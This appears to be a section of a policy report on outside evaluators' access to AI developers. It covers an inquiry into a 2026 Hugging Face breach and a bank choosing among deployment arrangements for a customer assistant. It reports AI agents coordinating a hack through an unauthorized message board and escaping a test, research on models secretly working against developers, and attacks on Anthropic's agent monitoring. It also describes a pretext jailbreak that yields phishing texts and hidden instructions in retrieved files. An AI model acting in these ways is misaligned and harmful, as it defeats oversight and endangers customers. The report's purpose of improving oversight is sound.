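A few outsiders have recently received much more access than any customer. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own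 risk-assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

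Anthropic had a much broader right to redact at least one assessment that METR published after this announcement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the company could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the missing information mattered to the findings. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR used a private version of the Risk Report and a large amount of other unpublished data to reach that view.

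OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations in November 2026. The organizations' own announcements and Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show that the terms differ.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
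| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. Its staff can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. The full, unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined and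 how that affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment for the work.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under another term, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also means that an employee's warning about a problem that left no record may never become public.

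Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the program falls far short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

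Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026, one METR employee with this kind of access spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A customer such as the bank benefits only indirectly, because these assessments concern the developer's training and internal use of its models. The bank can read the published reports before choosing a supplier, but it still has to test its own assistant.

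### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what investigators can miss if they lack an artifact. Hugging Face had the records from its own systems, while OpenAI had the models that carried out the attack and the records of what they wrote during it.

The only outside investigators of OpenAI's side were two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Goyal and colleagues write that the three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

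METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days through an unauthorized shared message board. But records can only show what the agents did and wrote that time. With access to the model, the investigators could have put it in the same situation again, changed one instruction at a time, and seen which change stopped the attack. Under Dehghantanha and Homayoun's proposed scheme for AI forensics, METR's investigation was grey-box, which supports a partial reconstruction and a probable cause.

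No law required OpenAI to allow an outside inquiry, so the inquiry depended on OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI could set its terms. Goyal and colleagues report that the breach didn't trigger California's reporting duty, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test.

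An investigator should ask for a preserved copy of the exact model, and for the right to query it and to add questions in response to the evidence. These terms are easier to agree on before an incident, when neither side knows what an inquiry would find.

### Secrecy, privacy and the evaluators' reply

The companies have several reasons to limit access. Anthropic says that some of its safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. Rules then under discussion would let employees watch the evaluators at work and stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

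In an earlier paper on evaluator access, Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its architecture. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model and study its filters would learn how to get around those filters. Access to training data and logs also raises privacy concerns, because they can contain personal information that belongs to neither the company nor the evaluator.

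The evaluators' main reply is that other industries have solved similar problems. Inspectors already work inside nuclear plants, banks and meat factories. Charnock and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments* that on-site access can be safer than remote access, because the company controls the devices and what leaves the building. They also suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before joining a competitor. If a company refuses a request, it should give the evaluator its reasons.

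Redaction is harder to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a training method may be valuable to a competitor and also explain why a model deceives its users. One person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that trusted experts can't simply replace public evidence. Cotra's reason is that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor of a company's accounts can apply agreed standards, so readers can trust the verdict without seeing every invoice. An AI evaluator has to rely much more on judgment, and other researchers need to see the evidence to challenge that judgment.

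This is a strong argument against letting a company redact anything it hasn't already published. Narrow redaction categories agreed in advance, as in Anthropic's October terms, protect customer data and architecture without letting the company hide an embarrassing result. If evidence can't be made public, someone outside the company's management should receive the full version. Transluce's agreement provides for this, but the committee that receives it belongs to the foundation connected with OpenAI, and a regulator would be more independent.

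All of these arrangements are also voluntary, so a company can decline. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. The EU's Code of Practice does require signatories to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models and to give them "appropriate" access, but it doesn't specify what access is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues' earlier paper proposes three levels, from black-box queries for a minor update to white-box access for a model with a large jump in capability.

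### A bank's customer assistant under four arrangements

Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers questions about accounts, cards and loans. It considers four ways to get one:

- **Fine-tuning service:** a developer fine-tunes its closed model on the bank's data and keeps the weights.
- **Cloud hosting:** a cloud company runs another developer's closed model, and the bank supplies only prompts and documents.
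- **On-premise licence:** a supplier installs a closed model on protected machines in the bank, with no outside connection. The licence lasts 90 days at a time and doesn't allow training.
- **Open weights:** the bank downloads a model, fine-tunes it and runs it on its own machines.

The table shows who can do each job.

| Task | Fine-tuning service | Cloud hosting | On-premise licence | Open weights |
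|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen the fine-tuning data | Bank, then developer | Not needed | Not needed | Bank |
| Test the assistant | Developer and bank | Bank; the developer tests the general model | Bank; the supplier tests before delivery | Bank |
| Repair the weights | Developer | Developer | Supplier prepares the repair, bank installs it | Bank |
| Filter requests and answers | Developer and bank | Host and bank | Bank, using the supplier's filter | Bank |
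| Keep logs | Developer and bank | Bank, and the host if its terms allow | Bank | Bank |
| Switch off the bank's assistant | Bank or developer | Bank, host or developer | Bank; the supplier only when the licence expires | Bank |
| Withdraw the model from all users at once | Developer | Developer, with its hosts | **No one** | **No one** |
| Notice an attacker who is also targeting other banks | Developer, among its own customers | Host, among its own customers | **No one** | **No one** |
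| Make a holder install a fix at once | Not needed, the developer installs it | Not needed, the host installs it | **No one** | **No one** |

The bank could partly fill one of these gaps by sharing warnings with other banks, as many already do about ordinary fraud.

The bank can switch off its own assistant in every arrangement, so it should name someone on each shift who may do so without asking permission. It should also keep a simple replacement ready, such as a page of standard answers and a phone number. An outsider's power to stop the model matters mainly if the bank refuses to act or an attacker has taken over its systems.

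The documents an assistant looks up need screening as well as the fine-tuning data, because the assistant can pass on a false interest rate or follow an instruction hidden in a file. Only the bank knows which documents are correct, so it should check them under all four arrangements.

Suppose that three weeks after launch, the bank's fraud team finds that when a user claims to be writing training material, the assistant writes convincing text messages in the bank's name that ask people for their passcodes. Under every arrangement, the bank's first steps are to save the conversations, block answers that mention passcodes, and switch the assistant off if the block doesn't work. The repair that follows differs by arrangement.

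With the fine-tuning service, the developer sends the same prompts to the original model. If the original refuses, fine-tuning caused the fault, and either the developer can add a patch or the bank can run a new training job that includes example refusals. If the original also complies, other customers have the same problem, and the developer should fix the model for everyone. The bank can't repair the weights itself, so its contract should already set a deadline for the developer's fix.

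With cloud hosting, the bank can tighten its instructions and its filter the same day. Only the developer can change the weights, and it may decide that writing a text message for a training course is acceptable. In that case, the bank has to rely on its own filter or change models. Depending on the model and the bank's data settings, the host may also have stored the conversations, which helps if the bank's own logs are incomplete.

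With the on-premise licence, the supplier doesn't know about the fault until the bank reports it. The bank removes customers' details from the conversations before sending them to the supplier. The supplier reproduces the fault on its own copy and prepares a new filter or repaired weights. Someone then carries the update into the building. This could take a week or more. The other banks that license the model remain exposed until they install the update, so the contract should oblige the supplier to warn them.

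With open weights, the bank can start the repair at once. A one-shot repair takes minutes, and testing it properly might take a day or two. The bank needs staff who can do this work. If it deleted the original aligned checkpoint, it will have to download that checkpoint again to find out where the fault came from. It should then report the fault to the developer and the model hub, which can post a warning.

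A large bank with its own machine-learning team could reasonably choose open weights, because it would control every repair. A small bank would probably be safer with a fine-tuning service or a cloud host, provided the contract specifies who does each job in the table and how quickly. If it can't get those terms, it should look for another supplier before it launches the assistant.
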